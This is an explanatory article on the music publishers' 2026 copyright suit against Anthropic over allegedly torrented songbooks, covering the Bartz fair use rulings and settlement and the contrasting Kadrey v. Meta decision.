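# The Pirate-Library Claim in the Music Publishers' 2026 Lawsuit Against Anthropic

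## What the publishers allege and the copyright law behind it

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit over song lyrics and sheet music. On 28 January 2026, a group of music publishers led by Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and two of its founders in federal court in California. The publishers had already sued Anthropic in 2023, objecting to its use of their lyrics to train Claude and to the lyrics that appeared in Claude's answers. In the second suit, they lead with the allegation that Anthropic downloaded songbooks from pirate libraries, websites that offer unauthorised copies of books in bulk.

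The reason lies largely in a third case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, the US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. He did not extend the defence to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the authors' claims over those copies proceeded toward trial, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). After that ruling, a plaintiff had good reason to plead the downloading as a separate wrong, since that claim would survive even if a court excused the training.

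This is an inference about strategy, though outside observers have drawn it too. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases, described the publishers' earlier attempt to add a piracy claim as an effort to create a "Bartz II". The publishers give a plainer account in Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). They say they learned of the downloading only in July 2025, through *Bartz*, and filed a new suit because Anthropic had successfully opposed adding the claim to the old one.

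The second suit is only partly about piracy. When the publishers filed it, they listed 714 songs under the downloading claim and 20,517 under the claims about training and Claude's output.

### The parties, the court and the two suits

The plaintiffs are nineteen companies. One is Concord Music Group, an independent publisher based in Nashville. Sixteen belong to Universal Music Publishing Group, one of the largest music publishers in the world, and two are ABKCO companies from New York. A music publisher owns or controls the rights in songs, licenses them for uses such as recordings, films and printed sheet music, and passes a share of the income to the songwriters.

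Anthropic is a San Francisco company founded in 2021. The two individual defendants are Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Benjamin Mann, a founder who works on its technical staff.

Both suits are before Judge Eumi K. Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Jose. Judge Alsup decided *Bartz* in the same district. One district judge's ruling does not bind another, so Judge Lee can adopt all, part or none of his reasoning.

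The publishers brought the first suit (No. 5:24-cv-03811, "Concord I" in the filings) in October 2023 over 499 songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026), the court approved an agreement in January 2025 requiring Anthropic to maintain "guardrails" against lyrics in Claude's answers, and two months later Judge Lee denied a preliminary injunction because money could compensate for any harm. In October 2025 she refused to let the publishers add the piracy claim. The two sides have since filed competing motions on whether training on lyrics is fair use.

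The second suit (No. 5:26-cv-00880) appears in filings as "Concord II". Judge Lee called it the "BitTorrent Case", after the file-sharing system at issue, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026). She refused Anthropic's request to put the case on hold indefinitely because the publishers were asserting claims and legal theories that they had not asserted in the first suit. The publishers later amended the complaint, which covered roughly 21,000 works by August 2026. Judge Lee has since dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

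### The five original counts

A count is a separate legal claim within a complaint. The publishers began with five, and only the first names Amodei and Mann.

| Count | Claim | Defendants | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | 714 |
| II | Direct infringement in training and output | Anthropic | 20,517 |
| III | Contributory infringement, through Claude's users and licensees | Anthropic | 20,517 |
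| IV | Vicarious infringement, through Claude's users and licensees | Anthropic | 20,517 |
| V | Removal or alteration of copyright management information | Anthropic | 20,517 |

The publishers describe both lists of works as examples, so either could grow. The lists also concern different copies. Count I is about files from pirate libraries, while for Count II the publishers point mostly to lyrics websites, datasets compiled by third parties, and printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. They acknowledge that Anthropic denies having trained any commercial Claude model on the books it torrented from the two pirate libraries. The division between the counts is not exact, since one of the third-party datasets, The Pile, included a collection of pirated books called Books3.

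Press accounts have sometimes confused the two lists. IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting* describes the 20,517 works as works that Anthropic torrented, but the publishers tied that list to training, output and the removal of copyright information.

Copyright management information (CMI) is the title, author, owner and similar details attached to a work. Most of Count V concerns software that allegedly stripped CMI from web pages before training. The publishers also allege, in two brief passages, that Anthropic removed CMI or distributed works without it "in the process of torrenting". This allegation is in tension with their statement elsewhere in the complaint that the pirated songbooks carried the relevant information alongside the songs.

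### How a song ends up in a pirate library

A recorded song normally involves two copyrights, one in the composition, meaning the music and any words written for it, and one in the particular recording. A singer who records a new version of "Sweet Caroline" makes a new recording of the same composition. Record companies usually hold the rights in recordings, while publishers hold the rights in compositions. The publishers in this lawsuit are suing only over compositions.

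A claim about music can rest on the downloading of books because songs are printed in songbooks. Concord Music Group and the other plaintiffs license their songs to sheet music companies such as Hal Leonard and Alfred Music, which print these books. One example in the complaint is *The Best Songs Ever*, which contains "Candle in the Wind" and "Every Breath You Take". If somebody uploads an unauthorised digital copy of a songbook to a pirate library, anyone who downloads the file copies every song in it. The owner of each composition can object even though another company published the book.

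The complaint concerns two such libraries. The first, Library Genesis or LibGen, is a large collection run by anonymous operators, reportedly from Russia. At least two US federal courts have found it liable for wilful infringement, according to the publishers, and the US Trade Representative has listed it among notorious piracy markets since at least 2016. The second is Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. Other people copied LibGen to create a site called Z-Library, US authorities shut Z-Library down, and PiLiMi's operators mirrored its contents.

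The two collections overlapped heavily because of this shared origin. Citing the *Bartz* rulings, the publishers say that Anthropic took about five million book files from LibGen in 2021. Its engineers then compared these with the roughly seven million available through PiLiMi, and in 2022 the company took only the about two million it lacked.

It is part of the record in *Bartz* that Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books. The publishers allege, but have not yet proved, that their songs were among them. Their evidence is indirect. They searched the two libraries' catalogues, which list titles, authors and book numbers, and found many hundreds of books and loose pieces of sheet music containing their songs. This seems a reasonable method for books. The publishers also suggest that Anthropic probably torrented films and music recordings containing their compositions, but they name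 no such file and argue only from the company's long use of BitTorrent.

### How BitTorrent moves a file

In an ordinary download, one server sends a whole file to one user. BitTorrent spreads the work of sending the file among everyone who wants it. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) describes this process.

1. The user obtains a small torrent file. It contains none of the book or film itself. It describes the content: the names and sizes of the files, and a digital fingerprint for each of the equal-sized pieces into which the content is divided. A piece is commonly 256 kilobytes.
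2. The user's program contacts a tracker, a server that keeps a list of the computers currently sharing that content. These computers are the peers, and together they form the swarm.
3. The program connects to several peers and requests pieces from them, generally in random order. It checks each piece that arrives against the fingerprint in the torrent file.
4. Once a piece passes the check, the program announces to its peers that it now has that piece. They can request it at once, so a user may be uploading the early pieces while still waiting for the later ones.
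5. When the last piece arrives, the program has the complete content. According to the original user documentation archived by Debian, it continues to upload until the user tells it to exit.

Users who upload more also tend to download faster, because a program following Cohen's design sends data to four peers at a time and favours those sending it data fastest. The program rotates one of the four places among peers every thirty seconds, regardless of how much they have uploaded, which gives newcomers a chance to get data they can share in return.

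The rotating place matters for the lawsuit because it lets a program receive data without sending any. Still, BitTorrent programs normally upload, and anyone who ran a standard one with standard settings very probably did so. The publishers argue from the "two-way nature" of the protocol that Anthropic uploaded every book it downloaded, and they estimate that other users received each work thousands of times or more. The claim about uploading is a fair presumption, which evidence about Anthropic's software and settings could confirm or rebut. The estimate is much weaker, since the publishers cite no transfer records for it.

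### Two rights in one session

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a composition exclusive rights, mainly the rights to reproduce the work, prepare new works based on it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly. Anyone else who does one of these things needs permission or a legal excuse.

A single BitTorrent session can touch two of them. Saving a songbook to a disk makes a new copy, which falls under the reproduction right. Sending pieces of it to strangers in the swarm supplies the book to the public, which falls under the distribution right. The publishers plead both in Count I. (In Count II they add the rights over new works and public display, because Claude's answers may adapt lyrics or show them to users.)

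If a court accepted a research purpose as a justification for making a private copy, the defendant would still have to explain why the same purpose justified passing the book on to people who had no part in the research. The publishers could therefore win on distribution even if they lost on reproduction, provided that they can prove the uploading.

### Fair use

Fair use is the defence on which most of the litigation over AI training turns. A judge weighs four factors set out in the Copyright Act:

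- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work or merely replaces it;
- the nature of the work, since creative writing receives stronger protection than factual writing;
- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

No single factor decides fair use, and there is no formula for combining them. Song lyrics are creative, and a person who torrents a songbook takes all of it, so the second and third factors initially favour the publishers. The first and fourth are more open. On the fourth, the publishers point to the songbooks that Anthropic could have bought and to a newer market in licences for AI training. Universal's publishing arm has reached agreements in that market with two AI music companies, Udio and KLAY.

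Before weighing the first fair use factor, a court has to decide whether downloading a book and later training on it are one use or two. If they are one use, the purpose of training also bears on the download. If they are separate, the download has to be justified by itself, and a book that Anthropic stored but never used for training is especially hard to defend. The publishers argue that they are separate. They call the torrenting a "standalone act" of infringement and say any later training is irrelevant to it.

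### Direct and secondary liability

Direct infringement means the defendant did the copying or distributing itself. The copyright owner does not have to show that the defendant knew the act was unlawful, although knowledge can increase the damages.

Under secondary liability, a defendant is liable for someone else's infringement. It takes two forms in this litigation. Contributory infringement applies to a person who intentionally causes or encourages the infringement. Vicarious infringement applies to a person who has the right and ability to control the infringer's conduct and profits directly from it. Both forms require a direct infringer.

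The secondary claims in the original complaint, Counts III and IV, concerned direct infringement by people who used Claude to obtain lyrics. The publishers also said that uploading over BitTorrent had helped other users infringe, but they brought no separate secondary claim on that basis. They accused all three defendants of direct infringement for the torrenting, including Amodei, who they say approved and directed downloads that Mann carried out. Amodei's lawyers argued in August 2026 that the allegations against him describe contributory infringement at most, Music Business Worldwide reported.

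### What each kind of ruling decides

Two procedural stages recur in these cases, and a ruling at one means something quite different from a ruling at the other.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would plausibly amount to a violation of the law. In the publishers' first suit, Judge Lee dismissed the contributory and vicarious claims in March 2025 because the publishers had not alleged specific infringements by Claude's users, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World explained in *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). She let them file a revised complaint with more detail, and then allowed the claims to go ahead in the court's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). She did not find that anyone had infringed copyright. One passage of the ruling,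 quoted in Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*, begins "Accepting publishers' allegations as true".

Summary judgment comes later, after the parties have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. If the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, the judge can apply the law and decide the claim without a trial. Otherwise, the disputed questions go to a jury. Judge Alsup ruled on fair use in *Bartz* at this stage, and the first suit has reached it too.

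The second suit is still at the earlier stage. In its August 2026 motion, Anthropic challenged the output and CMI claims but did not ask Judge Lee to dismiss the torrenting and training claims. It contests those claims too, and its defence to the torrenting claim will have to rest on evidence that the two sides have not yet presented to her.

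## June to September 2025: the Bartz rulings on training and pirated copies

Thriller writer Andrea Bartz and non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 on behalf of a proposed class of copyright owners. Judge Alsup agreed to Anthropic's request to argue fair use before he decided whether to allow a class. He issued his ruling, *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 23 June 2025.

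Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so the judge had to draw every reasonable inference in the authors' favour. Where the evidence allowed more than one reading, his order gives the authors' version. There was no real dispute about the downloads themselves.

### What Anthropic downloaded and why it kept the files

Anthropic acquired three pirated collections in about eighteen months.

| Collection | Date | Book files | Information that came with it |
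|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | 196,640 | File names |
| LibGen | June 2021 | At least 5 million | Separate catalogue |
| PiLiMi | July 2022 | At least 2 million | Separate catalogue |

Mann downloaded the first two himself and, according to Judge Alsup, knew that both were pirated. Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers, but the judge wrote that it preferred to steal them to avoid what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog".

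Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", in the words of one exhibit. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

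The scans joined the pirated files in what Anthropic called a "research library" or "generalized data area". Engineers could open the books and choose the sets they thought best for training a particular model. They drew on parts of all three pirated collections. (This is compatible with Anthropic's denial about its commercial models if it never released the ones that it trained on the LibGen and PiLiMi files.)

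Anthropic did not train on every pirated book, and at some point it decided to stop training on any of them, but it kept the files. It planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". Much of the ruling depended on this decision to keep the files.

### One use or several

Judge Alsup first had to decide how many uses Anthropic had made of the books. Anthropic argued that it had made only one, training. The authors argued that it had made at least two, first building a library and then training models on parts of it.

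Judge Alsup sided with the authors. He relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, under which a court asks what the copier did with a work, regardless of intent, and may judge different uses of the same work separately. He also drew on a 1990s case about Texaco, which had paid for the copies of scientific articles in its central library. The copies employees kept in personal collections at their desks infringed, while those they occasionally used in the laboratory were plausibly fair.

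In *Bartz*, he separated three uses and weighed each of them.

| Factor | Copies for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | No summary judgment for Anthropic; trial to follow |

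Anthropic copied each selected book many times to train its models. It made a working copy, a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and a version in which numbers stood for short fragments of text. The authors said the finished model also contained a compressed copy, and the judge assumed this was true. He still found the use transformative, which in copyright law means that it gave the books a new purpose or character. He compared the models to a reader who studies good books to write new ones.

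The second fair-use factor went against Anthropic because the company had chosen the books for their expressive quality. The third favoured Anthropic. It had copied whole books, but training required billions of words, and the authors did not claim that any of their text had reached the public through Claude. On the fourth, the authors predicted an explosion of competing books. Judge Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same result, and that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from such competition. He assumed that a market in licences for AI training could develop, but held that the Act did not entitle authors to it. That holding is a problem for the music publishers, who point to such a market in their own case.

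The ruling on training did not address infringing outputs, because the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their work. The judge noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, and wrote that if there had been infringing outputs, "this would be a different case". The music publishers do allege infringing outputs, for the same 20,517 works as their training claim.

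Anthropic wanted the judge to treat its scanning of purchased books as a step in training, but he found the scanning fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned the printed copies and was entitled to keep them. It replaced each one with a digital copy that took up less space and was easier to search. It destroyed the originals, so the number of copies stayed the same, and it did not share the scans outside the company.

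The judge assumed that the authors had lost some sales, since Anthropic might otherwise have bought digital editions from them. He held that the Act gave them no right to charge separately for the change of format, and he treated the fourth factor as neutral. The music publishers must also contend with this part of the ruling, because their Count II covers scanned books too.

Judge Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against Anthropic on the pirated library copies. The company had acquired the files to build a general library for any number of purposes, including training. He found nothing transformative about this use because the library served the same purpose as a purchased one. On the third factor, the amount copied, Anthropic had no right to hold even one copy of these books and had taken millions of them whole. On the fourth, the effect on the market, the pirated copies displaced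 demand for the authors' books "copy for copy".

Anthropic replied that one lost sale was too small to count. The judge reasoned that if the law allowed everyone to do what Anthropic did, anyone with a loose plan to write a review or train a model could take a book without paying.

When Anthropic trained on a pirated file, the training copy was therefore fair use, but the library copy it was made from was not, at least on the facts as the judge had to take them.

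### What Judge Alsup decided about piracy and what he left open

Judge Alsup's order included a statement about piracy that was broader than his ruling. He doubted that anyone could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was available to buy. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the downloader immediately used the copy for a transformative purpose and then discarded it.

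He then wrote that he "need not decide this case on that rule". He based his ruling on the facts that Anthropic had not used the files only for training and had kept them after deciding not to train on them again. He did not decide the case of someone who downloads a pirated book solely to train a model and deletes it afterwards. As the copyright lawyer Barry Sookman noted in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025), the court did not rule on whether downloading for training could be fair use. The broad statement shows other judges what Judge Alsup thought, but it was not necessary to the result.

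The judge denied Anthropic's request to treat the pirated library copies as training copies. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages, including whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully. Buying a book later would not cancel liability for downloading it earlier, though it could affect the damages. He did not rule on the copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because there was too little evidence about them.

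It was less clear whether Anthropic could still argue fair use at that trial. In June the judge had written that fair use did not justify the pirated copies. In July, in an order on the proposed class, he went further, writing that Anthropic "is liable for all pirated copies", whether or not it had trained on them. After Anthropic objected, he qualified this in the court's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), dated 11 August, saying that Anthropic would have every opportunity to prove its defence. The jury would find the facts about how Anthropic had used the files, and he would then decide whether the use was fair.

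In *Bartz*, the judge rejected Anthropic's defence on the evidence then available and gave strong reasons to expect it to fail again, but left the final decision to a trial. That trial never took place, so the case ended without a finding of liability for piracy.

### Why the later training did not excuse the download

Anthropic argued that a court should look at the final purpose, and that if training was fair, the copying that made it possible should be fair too. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade copied the software in Sega's video game cartridges to work out how to make compatible games, and the appeals court excused the intermediate copies.

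Judge Alsup distinguished such cases from Anthropic's by how the copies were obtained and what was done with them. Accolade had bought the cartridges it copied. Google had borrowed books from libraries that already held authorised copies. The maker of an image search engine had copied full-sized pictures only to make thumbnails, then deleted the full-sized copies. Anthropic had no authorised copies to begin with, did not use every file, and deleted none. The books were also on sale, and Anthropic later bought millions of them.

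Anthropic's own lawyer gave Judge Alsup two further arguments. At the hearing, the judge asked about someone who pirates a book and says he plans to review it. The lawyer answered, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose," and said he would want to know whether the person had kept the copy afterwards or had a second purpose for it. Judge Alsup applied that test to Anthropic, which had kept all its pirated copies.

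Anthropic (2025) challenged the ruling on 14 July in a motion for an early appeal or, failing that, reconsideration. It said it had been given no chance to answer the theory on which it lost, because the authors had never accused it of building a library and had themselves written that it downloaded the books "to train its large language models". It also pointed out that another judge in the district, ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Judge Alsup, had assessed Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose.

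The judge has the stronger argument on the procedural complaint. The authors had called the downloading a "standalone act of infringement", and Anthropic had tried to rebut that in its reply. Both sides had also cited earlier cases about building libraries. The judge's order may have given the word "library" more emphasis, but the parties were clearly disputing whether to judge the download separately.

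The substance of the ruling is a closer question. The ruling is most persuasive for books that Anthropic never used. A company that justifies its copying by a need for training data should be able to say which data it needed, and Anthropic would not. It had produced a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixes, but then took it back. In August the judge wrote that most of the pirated books might never have been used for training. Because a defendant has to prove fair use, the missing evidence counted against Anthropic.

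This reasoning is less persuasive for books that did go into training. Choosing good material means looking through more than is used, so gathering a large pool of candidates could be seen as the first stage of training. Keeping the files after 2022 does not by itself show why Anthropic downloaded them in 2021. Some of the evidence for a library came from Turvey, who joined Anthropic long after the torrenting had finished. A trial could have tested whether the engineers intended to build a general library when they downloaded the files or only to collect training data.

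The reasoning about lost sales also has a weak point. Anthropic argued that it could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand without paying the authors anything. Judge Alsup answered that it had done neither. That is a good answer on whether the download was lawful, but it does not show that each pirated copy cost an author the price of a new book.

### The class and the pirate libraries' catalogues

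On 17 July 2025, Judge Alsup allowed the case to proceed as a class action over the books from LibGen and PiLiMi. The class consisted of the owners of the right to reproduce those books, including authors who had transferred that right to a publisher for royalties. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN (the standard number for published books) or Amazon's equivalent. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Owners of works registered in time can claim statutory damages without proving actual loss, in an amount within a range the law sets for each work.

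Anthropic objected that nobody could reliably identify millions of books and their owners. The court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) explains that the pirate libraries had largely solved this problem themselves. While the LibGen files were still downloading, Mann had separately obtained the library's catalogue and pointed out two of its columns to colleagues. One contained ISBNs, and the other contained hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. If the hash of a file on Anthropic's computers matched the one in the catalogue, the authors could show that Anthropic had received exactly the file listed there. They could then use the ISBN to find the copyright registration and the probable owner.

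The catalogue contained errors, but Anthropic could not show that they were common. Its expert had reviewed 13,733 complaints that LibGen's users had posted over several years, about one for every 400 books. The judge took this to suggest an error rate below one per cent. He could check this against the PiLiMi catalogue because it still described the five million LibGen books that Anthropic had chosen not to download again.

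Books3 had no such catalogue. Some of its file names gave a title and an author, but others were private labels such as "math". Of its 196,640 files, 1,284 were empty and about 3,750 had only partial content. Judge Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3. He also refused to certify one for the scanned books, because he had already ruled that the scanning was fair use.

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a commentary from a non-profit organisation for authors, objected that the plaintiffs had not proposed the judge's definition of the class. He wrote it after they and Anthropic had filed their briefs, so neither side had properly addressed its consequences.

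### How the class raised the stakes

Ordinary statutory damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of six books by the three named authors, so they could recover at most $900,000 in statutory damages. For a class with millions of books, Anthropic multiplied $150,000 by five million, which comes to $750 billion. The judge answered that appeals court precedent barred him from refusing to certify a class on the ground that the potential damages were enormous.

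That figure was never realistic, because many of the files were duplicates or did not meet the registration rules. The final list had 482,460 works. Even so, the lowest ordinary award for that many works would have been about $362 million, and the highest about $72 billion. Class certification, more than the fair use ruling, made the piracy claim a threat to the company.

Anthropic tried to stop the case before the trial set for 1 December. It asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the certification of what it called a class of nearly seven million potential claimants, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). It also asked Judge Alsup to pause the proceedings, warning that appealing against a verdict might require a bond large enough to destroy the company. He refused on 11 August, writing that if Anthropic lost big, it would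 be because "what it did wrong was also big".

The next day he refused to allow an early appeal of the fair use ruling to the Ninth Circuit, according to Merchant & Gould's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*. Anthropic then filed an emergency motion asking the appeals court for a pause by 2 September. It argued that notifying up to seven million possible class members would irreparably harm its reputation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025). The two sides signed a settlement term sheet before the end of August.

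### The $1.5 billion settlement

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic is to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, which is four times the ordinary statutory minimum. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. Owners of 1,802 works had validly opted out on time, which left them free to sue separately.

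The class gave up its claims over what Judge Alsup had called past AI "inputs". These include the pirating of the listed books and the copying of them for training. Three kinds of claim survive:

- claims that Claude's outputs infringe a book, including past outputs;
- claims about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025;
- claims about works that are not on the settlement's list, even if they came from the same pirate libraries.

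The settlement covers only the works on its list. In his October 2025 opinion on preliminary approval, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge Alsup tied the class to that list to prevent later disputes over which books were covered. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected requests to add works, partly because owners of unlisted works had lost nothing and could still sue. A music publisher whose songs are not on the list can therefore bring a claim over the same downloads.

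Anthropic also has to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. It does not have to delete any model. Some class members had asked for that, and for attribution in Claude's answers, but Judge Martínez-Olguín said these requests went beyond the settlement.

PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reported a court-approved update in September 2026 that promised authors their first payments by 15 November. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website later gave the week of 23 November as the expected date. The first instalment is about 70 per cent of the award for each work, and the rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund.

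The settlement's $3,000 per work is a useful reference point for other copyright owners in negotiations, but it doesn't establish what the piracy claim was worth. Judge Alsup considered the authors' case on the downloading strong, though not certain to succeed. Anthropic was also paying to end the class's claims over training and scanning, on which it had already won, and to avoid a trial with billions of dollars at stake.

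### What the ruling is worth before Judge Lee

Judge Alsup's order does not bind Judge Lee, who must follow only the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, but its reasoning can influence her. Anthropic relied on the same principle in its July 2025 motion, which urged Judge Alsup to reconsider in light of *Kadrey* while describing that ruling as "not binding on this Court." Both sides can cite *Bartz*, the publishers on piracy and Anthropic on training.

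An appeal could have changed this, because a Ninth Circuit decision on whether to judge a download by itself or together with the training that followed would have bound every federal trial judge in California. Anthropic's request for review of the class certification was fully briefed when the parties settled. The final judgment then dismissed the case with prejudice, so the class cannot bring the same claims again, and neither side had a reason to challenge the fair use order. One appeal followed, but it concerns two law firms that received no share of the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

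The facts in the order also have limited force, because no jury tested them and the judge had drawn inferences in the authors' favour.

*Bartz* also gives the publishers little support for their claim about uploading. The class claim concerned only reproduction, and Judge Alsup did not decide whether Anthropic had sent pieces of the books to other BitTorrent users or whether fair use could excuse it. Soon after his rulings, the publishers tried to bring piracy into their first suit.

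## The rival view: judging a download by what it was for

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district treated similar downloads far more leniently. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, decided on 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Meta had made fair use of books it took from pirate libraries to train its Llama language models. He judged the downloading by its purpose. He considered the training highly transformative, and because Meta had downloaded the books for that training, "so too was Meta's downloading of those books".

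Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, brought the case. Judge Chhabria had not certified a class, so the ruling affects only their claims.

### How Meta got the books

Meta first tried to buy licences. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training, some ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether the books were useful for training. If they were, it planned to license them or similar works.

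In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies instead. It gave up on licences once it confirmed that LibGen held most of the works certain publishers could offer. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of LibGen, Z-Library and other pirate collections. In all, Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

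Meta's conduct was hardly more innocent than Anthropic's, but the evidence about how it used the files was different. Two Meta employees said that, as far as they knew, the company had used every download for training or related experiments, and the authors suing Meta had no evidence to contradict them. Anthropic had kept its files as a general library and would not show which ones it had used.

### Why the purpose of training covered the download

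The authors argued that a fair use defence requires starting from an authorised copy. They relied on *Atari v. Nintendo*, a 1992 decision of the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases. Judge Chhabria thought the Federal Circuit had read too much into the earlier cases it cited. He added that calling the download piracy "begs the question", because a court analyses fair use to decide whether the copying was unlawful.

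He agreed with Judge Alsup that the download and the training were different uses, but he held that a court must still consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose. He relied mainly on *Authors Guild v. Google*, usually called *Google Books*. In that 2015 case, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered Google's digital copies of books in light of the searchable database they were meant for.

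The authors objected that Meta had not trained on every copy it downloaded. Judge Chhabria answered that testing LibGen's books was a reasonable first step towards training. Meta had also compared later downloads with publishers' catalogues, but nothing suggested that this involved further copying. The authors had not proved that any unused duplicates existed, and fair use does not require a company to make as few copies as possible.

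They also said that Meta would otherwise have had to buy the books. Judge Chhabria replied with the example of a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library solely to write an article about such libraries. He wrote that this would almost certainly be fair use, although he conceded that Meta could more easily have obtained its books elsewhere. In his view, the loss of isolated sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative purpose. Judge Alsup had counted the same kind of loss against Anthropic.

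### Bad faith and help for pirate sites

Meta argued that the source of the books was irrelevant. Judge Chhabria disagreed, and identified two ways in which it could matter.

One question was whether bad faith counts against fair use. The Ninth Circuit said in 2007 that anyone claiming fair use must act in good faith, but in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court doubted whether good faith has any role. Judge Chhabria shared that doubt. He reasoned that fair use protects new expression that does not replace the original, and that a copier's motives do not make replacement more or less likely. He added that even if bad faith counted, it would not change the result in Meta's case.

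He took help for pirate sites more seriously. If Meta's visits had earned the sites advertising revenue, or its downloads had helped other people obtain books without paying, that would have weighed against fair use under the first factor and even more under the fourth. The authors had no evidence that either had happened. One of Meta's experts accepted that the company had probably contributed bandwidth and storage to the BitTorrent network, depending on its settings. But nobody had shown what those settings were, or that the contribution had helped the pirate libraries. According to a source the authors cited, books made up less than one per cent of torrented material.

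The music publishers could try to provide this kind of evidence. Proof that Anthropic sent songbooks to other users would support their distribution claim, and under Judge Chhabria's approach it could also weaken Anthropic's defence of the download itself.

### If the training is not fair use

Under this approach, the download is only as defensible as the training. Judge Chhabria expected that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. He called this harm market dilution. Judge Alsup had dismissed the concern by comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, an analogy that Judge Chhabria called "inapt".

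Meta won because the thirteen authors had barely argued dilution and had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Other plaintiffs could make a stronger case on dilution. If they defeated the fair use defence for training, the developer could no longer use training to justify the download.

The choice of approach therefore determines how much the music publishers' piracy claim depends on their training claim. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, they could win on the 714 songs in the original downloading count even if they lost the training claim, which covers 20,517 songs. Under Judge Chhabria's reasoning, the downloading claim would largely depend on the outcome of the training claim if Anthropic could show it had downloaded the songbooks for training.

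### Why the uploading claim survived

Judge Chhabria did not extend his ruling to uploading. He wrote that reproduction and distribution are separate rights, which a court must consider separately. Neither side had properly asked for summary judgment on distribution, and the evidence was incomplete.

The parties disagreed about how much Meta had uploaded. They called uploading during a download "leeching" and uploading afterward "seeding". A Meta engineer had written a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching. The authors inferred that Meta must have uploaded at least some data. Meta replied that this would not prove it had uploaded any of the authors' own books.

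In March 2026, Judge Chhabria let the authors add a claim for contributory infringement, on the theory that Meta's uploading had helped other BitTorrent users infringe. Their lawyers had overlooked this claim until the company Entrepreneur Media brought it against Meta. The judge called their excuse for the delay "lame" and granted the request "reluctantly" in the *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026).

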